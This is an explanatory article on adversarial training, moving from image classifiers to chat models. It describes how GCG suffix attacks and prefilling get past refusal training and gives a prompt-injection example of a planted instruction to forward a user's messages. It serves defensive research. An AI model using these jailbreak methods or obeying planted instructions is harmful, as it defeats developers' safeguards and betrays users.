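# Adversarial training of instruction-tuned language models against universal prompt attacks

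## Adversarial training for image classifiers and attacks on chat models

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. A search procedure looks for changes to each training example that would make the current model fail, and the model then learns from the changed examples. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers. They have since applied it to instruction-tuned language models, the kind behind chat assistants, because a short string of text added to a prompt can make such a model carry out a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Some strings work for a great many different requests, and researchers call these universal attacks. Nearly all the vocabulary and much of the mathematics of the text methods come from the work on images.

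### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An image classifier takes the colour values of an image's pixels and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the classifier mislabel it. Ordinary training does not protect against this. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues keep public tables of results in *RobustBench* for several image collections, including CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. An ordinarily trained network in the CIFAR-10 table labels 94.78% of the test images correctly, but 0.00% when an attacker may alter them within the customary limit.

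That limit is 8/255 per pixel. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. The change δ must therefore satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε with ε = 8/255, where ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest entry in δ. For ImageNet, a much bigger collection with a thousand classes, the usual ε is 4/255. The changes the attacker may make are called the perturbation set. This set roughly approximates the changes that leave an image looking the same to a person, but it is easy to search, and anybody can check whether an image lies inside it.

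Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, and L the loss, which grows as the network puts less probability on y. The inner maximisation looks for the allowed change to x that makes the loss largest for the current weights, which is exactly the attacker's problem. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce these worst-case losses, averaged over the data 𝒟. A low enough worst-case loss would guarantee that no allowed change can do harm. The guarantee holds only if the search has found the worst change, and nobody can count on that for large networks.

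Mądry and colleagues approximate the worst change with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here:

1. Start from the image plus a random change inside the bound.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each colour value it gives the direction, up or down, that raises the loss.
3. Move every colour value by a fixed step α in that direction, ignoring how steep the slope is.
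4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the bound (the "projection"), and return to step 2.

One round of the attack is δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇L)), where Π is the projection. The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven rounds with a step of 2 and a bound of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. Training then used the altered image as a normal example, with its original label, to update the weights. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the true worst case gives a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold for real networks, because their loss has kinks and the attacks are only approximate, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

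A few steps of hill-climbing might stop far short of the worst case, since the loss surface has many separate peaks. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not find inputs with much higher loss than PGD finds, and that a network robust to PGD would resist all such attacks.

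The fast gradient sign method is a weaker search that takes a single large step. A network trained with it overfitted to the narrow family of examples it produces and had no robustness to PGD. The attacks used in adversarial training therefore limit how robust the model becomes. Network size also mattered, since small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

### How robust image classifiers have become

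The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 2017 labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images. Researchers have since improved on both of the 2017 network's figures, mostly by using bigger networks and very large numbers of synthetic training images.

RobustBench scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its top CIFAR-10 model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. Some results outside the RobustBench leaderboards are higher. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* by Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reports a slightly higher score on CIFAR-10.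 On ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) scored well above the RobustBench leader in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* by training a one-billion-parameter network on about a billion captioned web images. In the table, clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images a model labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under AutoAttack.

| Test set and bound | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
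|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues (RobustBench leader) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MIMIR Swin-L (RobustBench leader) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

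Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, later reported 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet. The image problem is still not solved. The best CIFAR-10 models get about one in four attacked images wrong, even though they choose among only ten classes and their designers knew the kind of attack in advance.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The clean column might suggest otherwise because the ordinarily trained networks in the table are small and old compared with the robust ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinarily trained models of the same or a closely related architecture. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet, at the bounds used above. The ten most robust ImageNet models trailed the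 best ordinary model by 13.06 points.

Scale alone probably won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a range of networks on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality and fitted curves to the results. On those curves, CIFAR-10 robustness levels off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then current. They also showed people the images that had fooled their best network. Human accuracy levelled off near 90% as well, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer looked like their original label. Even in the field's cleanest setting, then, the 8/255 bound allows some changes that make the original label wrong, although it is meant to allow only changes that preserve it.

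The scores may also be somewhat too high. The leading CIFAR-10 model trained on 300 million synthetic images, and *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) reports that the test images that gain most from such data are those that most closely resemble a synthetic image. Training on the most similar 1% or so could give about as much robustness as the full set. A fixed set of attacks can also miss weaknesses. The second-placed CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%. Croce and colleagues welcome such adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. They also exclude several types of defence from the benchmark, such as those that add randomness, on the grounds that these often make gradients hard to use without making the model much more robust.

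Robustness to one set of perturbations carries over only partly to others. Wang and colleagues trained their ImageNet model solely on changes with a per-pixel limit. It held up almost as well (70.4%) when the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the change, but fell to 46.7% when the limit applied to the sum of all the pixel changes. Adversarial training improves average accuracy across the whole set of natural disturbances, but can reduce it on individual ones. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 74.4%, while three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%.

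Adversarial training takes a lot of compute even for small images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-round attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary step.

### Language models, refusals and two kinds of attack

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands or more. It first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a vector of often several thousand real numbers. Everything after that is arithmetic on vectors, much as in an image classifier. The model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. For a text of n tokens, this is written p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), and the probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. To produce an answer,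 a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

At each step, a language model is a classifier whose labels are the tokens in its vocabulary. Unlike an image classifier, it classifies hundreds of times in a row, and each choice becomes part of the next input.

A model trained only on web text continues whatever text it gets, so it may follow a question with more questions. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on requests paired with good answers, and usually also on judgements about which of two answers is better. The part called refusal training pairs harmful requests, such as a request for help with a crime, with replies that decline. This makes a refusal the most likely continuation, but it does not reliably remove what the model learned earlier. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*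 (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes refusal training as an after-the-fact repair of models that can already generate harmful content.

Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), treats image attacks and jailbreaks as parts of the same subject. It defines jailbreaking as a user's attempt to design prompts that make a language model produce objectionable content. The first jailbreaks were written by hand and were often elaborate fictional scenarios in which a harmful answer seemed to be called for.

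Unlike a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, prompt injection is an attack on the user by someone who plants instructions in text the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. For example, a page that a user asks an assistant to summarise might contain an instruction to forward the user's messages to a stranger. The attack works because the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved document reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and only markers and training separate instructions to follow from text to read. Refusal training doesn't help much, because the planted instruction may be harmless in other circumstances, as a request to forward an email normally is.

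### How GCG finds a suffix for one request

Zou and colleagues automated jailbreaking with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which leaves the harmful request as it is and appends a suffix, 20 tokens long in their experiments and usually meaningless to a reader. Finding an effective suffix is hard partly because there are so many candidates, about 10⁹⁰ of that length with the 32,000-token vocabulary of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. Unlike a pixel, which can be made slightly brighter, a token can only be swapped for a different token, so the search can't move gradually from one suffix to the next.

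A search also needs a number to minimise. Zou and colleagues used the negative logarithm of the probability, given the request and the suffix, of an opening phrase in which the model agrees and restates the request. A specific harmful answer would be a worse target because many different answers would serve the attacker equally well, and the text of any one of them fits only one request. Targeting only the first word of an agreeable reply doesn't work either, because the search can succeed with a suffix that changes the subject to something harmless. The opening phrase is a proxy for the harmful content, which is not part of the loss. The method relies on the model's tendency to continue with what it promised once it has begun an answer this way.

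The search then repeats two steps. The first uses a gradient to shortlist replacement tokens. A "one-hot" vector represents a token with a 1 at its place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by a table gives the token's embedding, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the vector. Each entry in the gradient corresponds to one token in the vocabulary and roughly estimates how the loss would change if that token replaced the current one. GCG keeps the 256 most promising replacements at each of the 20 positions, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.

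These estimates are reliable only for changes much smaller than replacing a token, so the second operation checks them against the actual loss. GCG draws 512 of the swaps at random, runs the model on each resulting prompt, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. The search is greedy because it takes the best single swap it tested without planning ahead. GCG then computes fresh gradients and repeats the process, for 500 rounds in total.

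Like PGD, GCG repeatedly uses the gradient to decide where to move. It needs no projection, because every candidate is already a legitimate string of tokens. But its gradient is only a rough guide, so it checks many candidates in each round. Five hundred rounds of 512 checks take 256,000 runs of the model for one suffix, compared with seven gradient computations for one of Mądry's training images.

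On single harmful requests, GCG succeeded 99% of the time against Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with weak safeguards, and 56% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, an older method that is nearly identical but chooses one position before each swap, succeeded 95% and 45% of the time. The gap was much wider on the harder task of forcing the model to output an exact harmful sentence, where GCG succeeded 88% of the time on Vicuna and 57% on Llama-2, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. Two other earlier optimisers, PEZ and GBDA, never succeeded at that task on either model. These are small models from 2023, long since superseded, so the results show that the search works but are little guide to how today's assistants would fare. Zou and colleagues also made the attack universal by optimising one suffix against many requests at once.

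Figures like these are attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. For images, success can be counted automatically because the label is either right or wrong. For text, a person or a program has to judge the answer. Checking for an exact sentence is easy, but for ordinary requests Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the model made "a reasonable attempt" at the task, which could require a human decision. Robey's thesis compares six automatic judges with the majority vote of three human annotators. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. When Zou and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2, they sampled eight answers per prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. Two attack success rates are comparable only if the judge and the number of attempts are the same.

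Zou and colleagues were pessimistic about what the history of image defences means for text. They observed that the best image defences see almost no practical use because they take too much computing, lower ordinary performance and cover only a narrowly defined attack. Whether language models must repeat that history depends on which parts of the image method have a counterpart in text. The min-max formula carries over easily, with δ as a change to the prompt, but its parts are harder to supply. The loss L needs a correct label, and a chat model has countless acceptable replies and countless harmful ones. The bound ε needs a measure of distance, yet adding the word "not" to a request can reverse its meaning. PGD needs small steps, which are possible with token embeddings but not with the tokens themselves.

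## Changing the training objective from classification to text generation

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to keep the correct label when an attacker alters the picture, but a chat model has no single correct reply to keep. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) calls the image goal "label invariance" and the usual goal for text "output safety", which means that the model avoids harmful text whatever the prompt. The prompt matters only as a possible trigger for such text, so an attacker may change its meaning freely. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models and defences against them, similarly distinguishes training on altered images, which makes a classifier's output vary less as its input varies, from training on jailbreaks, which restricts what a model outputs.

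### From a label to a sequence of tokens

To make an answer more or less likely, the training program first needs its probability. For a request x and an answer y of T tokens, this is

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where y with the subscript "<t" means the tokens of the answer before position t. The product shrinks fast. If a model gives every token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. Programs therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum with one term per token. The negative of that sum is the usual training loss. For an image classifier the same loss has a single term, the negative log-probability of the label.

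The standard image attack, which raises the loss on the true label, is untargeted: any wrong label will do. The direct equivalent for text would be to make a refusal as unlikely as possible. But a prompt can make one particular refusal unlikely by getting the model to word it differently, change the subject or produce gibberish, and none of that helps an attacker. Attacks on chat models are therefore usually targeted. The attacker picks a harmful answer h and looks for the change that makes it most likely:

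$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\;-\log p_\theta(h\mid x+\delta)$$

Here x + δ stands for any change the attacker may make, including an appended suffix. GCG minimises this kind of loss, with h set to an affirmative opening phrase.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, compared training against the two kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B. Untargeted training harmed general performance less than targeted training did, and its robustness was comparable or slightly worse under most attacks. It was much less robust against GCG and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there.

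### The toward, away and utility losses

Once the search has found an attack, the weights must change to counter it. The obvious step is to lower the probability that the attacker raised, p(h | x + δ), and the term that does so is the away loss. On its own it leaves open what the model should write instead, and the lost probability could go to nonsense or to a reworded version of the same harmful answer. A toward loss therefore raises the probability of a refusal r to the same attacked prompt. A model that refused every request would do very well on both terms, so a utility loss trains it to give good answers u to ordinary requests x′, with no attack present. Together they make

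$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{-\alpha_t\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta^{*})}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\underbrace{\alpha_a\log p_\theta(h\mid x+\delta^{*})}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\,\alpha_u\log p_\theta(u\mid x')}_{\text{utility}}$$

averaged over the training data, with the α's as weights. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use this form in CAT, a method that attacks the prompt's embeddings. They set the toward and away weights to 0.5 and the utility weight to 1, and train on seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

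This differs slightly from the min-max problem in image classification, where the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. The away term still fits that pattern, but the toward term doesn't, because the attack doesn't search for the prompt that makes a refusal least likely. Xhonneux and colleagues considered running a separate attack for each term but left it for future work, partly because of the extra computation. In Hu and colleagues' formula, both terms fit the min-max pattern, because the attacker maximises the difference log p(h) − log p(r) and the defender minimises it.

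Researchers have used two versions of the away loss, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose that under attack a model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.3 and the refusal 0.5, with the remaining 0.2 spread over other replies. The toward loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69 in natural logarithms. The away loss in the formula above is log 0.3, or −1.20. Mazeika and colleagues instead use −log(1 − p) in R2D2, which trains against GCG suffixes, and here that gives −log 0.7, or 0.36. The two versions behave very differently as the harmful answer becomes less likely:

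| Probability p of the harmful answer | −log(1 − p) | log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.357 | −1.20 |
| 0.03 | 0.030 | −3.51 |
| 0.003 | 0.003 | −5.81 |
| 0.0003 | 0.0003 | −8.11 |

The loss −log(1 − p) cannot go below zero, and its gradient shrinks as p approaches zero. This gradient is the gradient of log p multiplied by p/(1 − p), which is 0.43 when p is 0.3 but only 0.003 when p is 0.003. By contrast, log p has no lower limit. Every tenfold cut in p lowers it by 2.3, whether p falls from 0.3 to 0.03 or from 0.0003 to 0.00003. The toward loss in the example can fall by at most 0.69. Training with log p can therefore keep lowering the total loss by making an already unlikely answer still less likely, even if the model's ordinary answers get worse.

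Xhonneux and colleagues met this problem in their preliminary experiments. The away loss tended to dominate, and models stopped answering harmless requests when training reduced it too far. The toward loss caused similar trouble, so they gave each loss a cut-off below which its slope shrinks to a thousandth of its normal value. The cut-offs were usually −5 for the away loss and 0.5 for the toward loss. In the example, the losses would reach these cut-offs when the probability of the harmful answer had fallen to about 0.007 and that of the refusal had risen to about 0.61.

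The evidence on using a loss with a built-in floor conflicts. Mazeika and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues both trained more robust models with −log(1 − p), but Xhonneux and colleagues tried it and could not find a model that was both robust and useful. One reason may be the fading gradient. A long answer, like the 100-token answer above, can have a tiny probability from the start, so −log(1 − p) for the whole answer gives almost no signal. Applying the loss to each token separately avoids this, and Sheshadri and colleagues do so when they train a model to forget a topic. The experiments differ in their models, attacks and ordinary training data, so they can't show which version is better in general.

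### Preventing collapse

Training without such limits went badly in an early experiment. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-1-7B, a small model from Meta, on Alpaca, a collection of mostly harmless instructions with answers. They note that a model trained only on harmful prompts paired with refusals quickly starts to refuse everything, so they mixed harmful prompts into the Alpaca data, using one a fifth of the time. These prompts came from a large set that people had written to test a model's safeguards, and each was paired with a stock apology.

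Training on the mixture barely reduced the model's compliance with harmful requests. After ordinary Alpaca training, the model complied with 95% of harmful requests as written and 96% with an adversarial suffix attached. With harmful prompts mixed in from the start, the figures were 94% and 96%. Training a finished Alpaca model on the mixture for another 500 steps gave 89% and 95%. The model had hardly learned to refuse even plain harmful requests, so an attack had little refusal behaviour to overcome. Jain and colleagues also did not search for attacks during training, because GCG was too slow. Their result is therefore weak evidence about true adversarial training, where the attacks adapt as the model changes.

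Jain and colleagues also tried adding an ascent step, which raises the loss on a harmful answer. In the notation above, this minimises log p(h) with no cut-off. The model then answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". When they reduced the share of harmful prompts to 10% and then 5%, the model still repeated a single token in reply to almost every prompt. They considered the model unusable and reported no robustness figures.

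Cut-offs are one way to prevent this. Another is to set a finite goal for the gap between the refusal and the harmful answer. Xhonneux and colleagues do this in CAPO, which adapts a method for training on pairs of better and worse answers called identity preference optimisation (IPO). CAPO minimises

$$\left(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2},\qquad m=\log\frac{p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta^{*})}{p_{\theta_0}(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(h\mid x+\delta^{*})}{p_{\theta_0}(h\mid x)}$$

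where θ₀ stands for the weights before adversarial training. The margin m compares how strongly the new model favours the refusal under attack with how strongly the original model favoured it without one. The constant β sets the goal, and a smaller β demands a wider margin.

To continue the example, suppose the original model gave the refusal a probability of 0.8 and the harmful answer 0.1 without an attack, or odds of 8 to 1. Under attack the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, so m is log(5/3) − log 8, or −1.57. With β = 0.25, the target for m is 2, and the loss is (−1.57 − 2)², or about 12.7. The loss reaches zero when the odds under attack are about 59 to 1. It rises again at higher odds, so training doesn't keep making the harmful answer less likely.

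Xhonneux and colleagues argue that this loss implicitly keeps the model close to the original, and they train CAPO without any ordinary requests. In their tests, Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answered 90% of 40 harmless requests after CAPO training, compared with 65% after CAT. But the loss offers only limited protection because it depends on the ratio of two probabilities. A refusal at 0.9 and a harmful answer at 0.015 score the same as 0.09 and 0.0015, even though in the second case nine tenths of the probability has moved to other replies. The preference loss gave no robustness by itself. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained without attacks, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points on Gemma, a small Google model, and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-Mini.

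A third safeguard compares the new model with the original on ordinary requests, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\theta_0}\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_{v}p_{\theta_0}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

The sum runs over the possible next tokens v, and it is zero only when both models give every token the same probability. Adding it to the loss as a penalty has a different effect from training on good answers. Suppose the original model begins a reply with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Certainly" 40% of the time, and the dataset's answer begins with "Certainly". The utility loss pushes "Certainly" towards 100%, whereas the KL penalty keeps the 60–40 split.

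Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results with the KL penalty than with the utility loss. They suggest that the penalty helps most when the answers in the dataset are worse than those the model would write itself. Hu and colleagues also replaced the utility loss with a KL penalty, and found that removing the cut-offs as well improved robustness. A model can therefore be trained without cut-offs if something else limits how much it changes. Both the utility loss and the KL penalty act only on the ordinary requests in the training data, and the trained model may still refuse harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones.

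### How far into an answer the training reaches

Training can be stable and still optimize the wrong objective. In the loss, r represents every safe reply and h every harmful one, but both are often very short. Mazeika and colleagues train towards one fixed refusal string, and Xhonneux and colleagues always use "Sorry, I can't do that". The harmful reply h is often just an affirmative opening, like GCG's target.

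Training against a complete harmful answer h can still lower the probability of only its first token, because the answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose a model gives the first token of h a probability of 0.3 and every later token a probability of 1. Cutting the first token's probability to 0.003 takes the away loss log p from −1.20 to −5.81, past the usual cut-off, but the model will still finish the harmful answer if anything gets it past the first token. Applying −log(1 − p) to each token would prevent this, since every later token would add its own loss, but it would also penalise harmless words such as "the" wherever they occur in the answer.

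Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that ordinary safety training takes this shortcut, and they call the result shallow safety alignment. They compared chat models with their base models on harmful answers to 330 requests, measuring how much each pair's next-token probabilities differed at each position. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

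Two further tests support their reading. Qi and colleagues made the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, so most of the apparent safety can come from the opening words alone. They then made the chat version begin its answers with the opening tokens of a harmful answer. This model had produced no harmful answers to the plain requests, but it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time after five such tokens and 57.0% after forty.

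Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores only the model's own answers, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom produces a harmful opening for the training to correct. They therefore made "recovery examples", in which a refusal follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, beginning the answers to the harmful requests with harmful text half the time.

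| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the same benchmark | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on Zou and colleagues' requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The model became only slightly less useful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. GCG's success fell much less than that of prefilling, which closely resembles the recovery examples. So either shallow training is only part of the reason suffixes work, or recovery examples only partly deepen the training.

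These models had not had adversarial training, so the objection might not apply to the toward and away losses. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this most directly. Prefilling succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original Llama-3-8B chat model, 13.5% after training with toward and away losses but no attacks, and 6.8% when the training included attacks. The true rates may be lower, because a manual check suggested that in some cases most of the successes counted by the automatic judge were mistakes. The training clearly affected more than the first tokens. It probably helped that Sheshadri and colleagues used full harmful answers written by another model and varied refusals rather than one fixed sentence, so the result is weaker evidence for methods that train on a short opening and a single refusal.

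Later work attributes shallowness to how gradients behave in training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens get stronger gradients because they influence everything that follows. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that gradients at later positions stay small because a base model tends to continue an answer as it began, and gives a theorem for supervised training and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a close relative of IPO. It suggests breaking that tendency at late positions in harmful answers, as recovery examples do.

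Changes in training affect the depth of safety alignment. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with preference training in stages. Across three models, staged training suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 an average of 2.7 times as much as standard DPO, and it also made the models more resistant to prefilling. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow stronger further into a harmful answer. These signs are clear only when a program inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. This suggests that a shallowly trained model may still recognise the harm in what it is writing but fail to act on it.

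Other researchers avoid relying on a refusal prefix or refusal strings. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment of the request and a decision before it replies, which spreads the training changes across the assessment instead of concentrating them in the first words of a refusal. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) uses no harmful examples and trains adversarially on 66 statements about personality traits, whereas similar earlier work used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples. Given these results, shallowness looks like a correctable fault of particular data and losses, and any model trained with toward and away losses needs to be tested with prefilling.

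### The advantage of a single safe answer

A chat model can give the same refusal to every harmful request, so the defender doesn't have to work out a different correct answer for each attack. Image classifiers lack this advantage because they must find the right label for every altered picture.

The away loss, which lowers the probability of the harmful answer, works with almost any change to the prompt because that answer is bad after any prompt. There is therefore less need to define which changes preserve meaning. The toward loss, which raises the probability of a refusal, still works only if the altered request is harmful. Adding "not" to a harmful request, for example, may make it harmless, and the new request may then deserve a proper reply.

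Much of the difficulty therefore shifts from choosing the right answer to deciding when to refuse. A classifier with an extra "don't know" label could also resist every attack by always choosing that label, and the collapse that Jain and colleagues describe is the equivalent in text generation. Even people find it hard to decide which requests a model should refuse. Mazeika and colleagues removed requests with both good and bad uses from their benchmark, such as writing encryption functions, which both security software and ransomware need. A model trained on the remaining clear cases gets little guidance on the ambiguous ones.

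Prompt injection removes almost all of the advantage. A model asked to summarise a web page should ignore any planted instruction and still write the summary. Refusing would block the attack but leave the user's task undone. The toward loss would therefore need a good summary of each page as its target.

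## Defining the set of attacks a text model must resist

The inner maximisation in adversarial training searches over a defined set of inputs. For images, that set is a small ball around each picture. Text has no agreed equivalent, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that it has no natural one either.

### Why safety puts no limit on the prompt

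If a photograph shows a cat, so does nearly every version of it in which no pixel changes by more than 8/255. One label from a person therefore covers this whole set of images, called the ball. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls this effect "label propagation". Any other answer inside the ball is a mistake, and a program can count such mistakes without asking anyone. Outside the ball, the correct label may change. An attacker with no limit could replace the cat with a dog, and a classifier that answered "dog" would be right.

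The next premise is the one behind "output safety", that a harmful answer is harmful whatever prompt drew it out. If f is the model, y(x) the correct label of image x, H the set of harmful answers and 𝒱* the set of all token strings, the two requirements are

$$\text{images:}\quad f(x')=y(x)\ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

$$\text{text:}\quad f(x')\notin H\ \text{ for every } x'\in\mathcal V^{*}$$

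The image requirement limits how far an attack can move from the original input x. The text requirement includes no original input, so there is no distance to limit. Rando and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks have no meaningful bound and observe that researchers almost always let the attacker use any prompt.

The premise that safety can be judged from the answer alone is nearly right, but it has exceptions. Rando and colleagues mention one themselves, in which a user pastes harmful text into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it. The answer contains harmful text, but the user gains nothing because they already had it. Harm therefore seems to depend on what the answer adds to the prompt. An attacker can also split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Each answer may be harmless by itself, so a rule that judges each answer separately misses the harm in the combination.

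The text requirement is also incomplete, because a model that refuses everything satisfies it. It does not work for prompt injection, because it assumes that whether a request deserves an answer depends only on what it asks. In prompt injection, the same action can be right when the user asks for it and wrong when a web page does.

None of these exceptions limits how far a prompt may move from a starting point. In prompt injection, for example, the attacker may write anything in the planted text. Anyone who wants to train or compare models has to choose a set of attacks, and the definition of safety doesn't determine which one. Each set that researchers have proposed for text lacks at least one advantage of the ball used for images: a fixed right answer, easy checking and easy search. Most also leave out attacks that work in practice.

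### Synonyms and small edits

Earlier work on text classifiers used something close to a ball. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace every word with a similar one, such as "films" with "movies". If S(x, i) is the list of words allowed at position i, including the original word, the attack set for a text of L words is

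$$B(x)=\{(\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_L):\ \tilde x_i\in S(x,i)\ \text{ for every } i\}$$

The lists of allowed replacements start from each word's eight nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors that keeps antonyms apart. A language model then removes replacements that make little sense in context. *SAFER* (2020) also limits the number of words the attacker may replace. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) covers changed characters as well as synonyms. Limits on character changes often use edit distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another.

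Even a set this narrow is too large to test exhaustively. The median film review in Jia and colleagues' tests has 10³¹ variants. Interval bound propagation computes with ranges of numbers instead of listing the variants. Suppose the first coordinates of the vectors for a word and its replacements are −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The method keeps only the range from −0.1 to 0.5. If the next layer computes 2a − b, where a lies in that range and b lies between 0 and 0.3, the result must lie between −0.5 and 1. Repeating this for every layer gives an upper bound on the loss. If that bound is low enough, no combination of replacements can change the predicted label.

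The ranges also contain vectors that don't correspond to any word, so the upper bound can be much higher than the true worst case. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their models to lower this bound. These models classified 75% of film reviews correctly when an attacker chose the replacements, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 35% for training that added altered reviews to the data.

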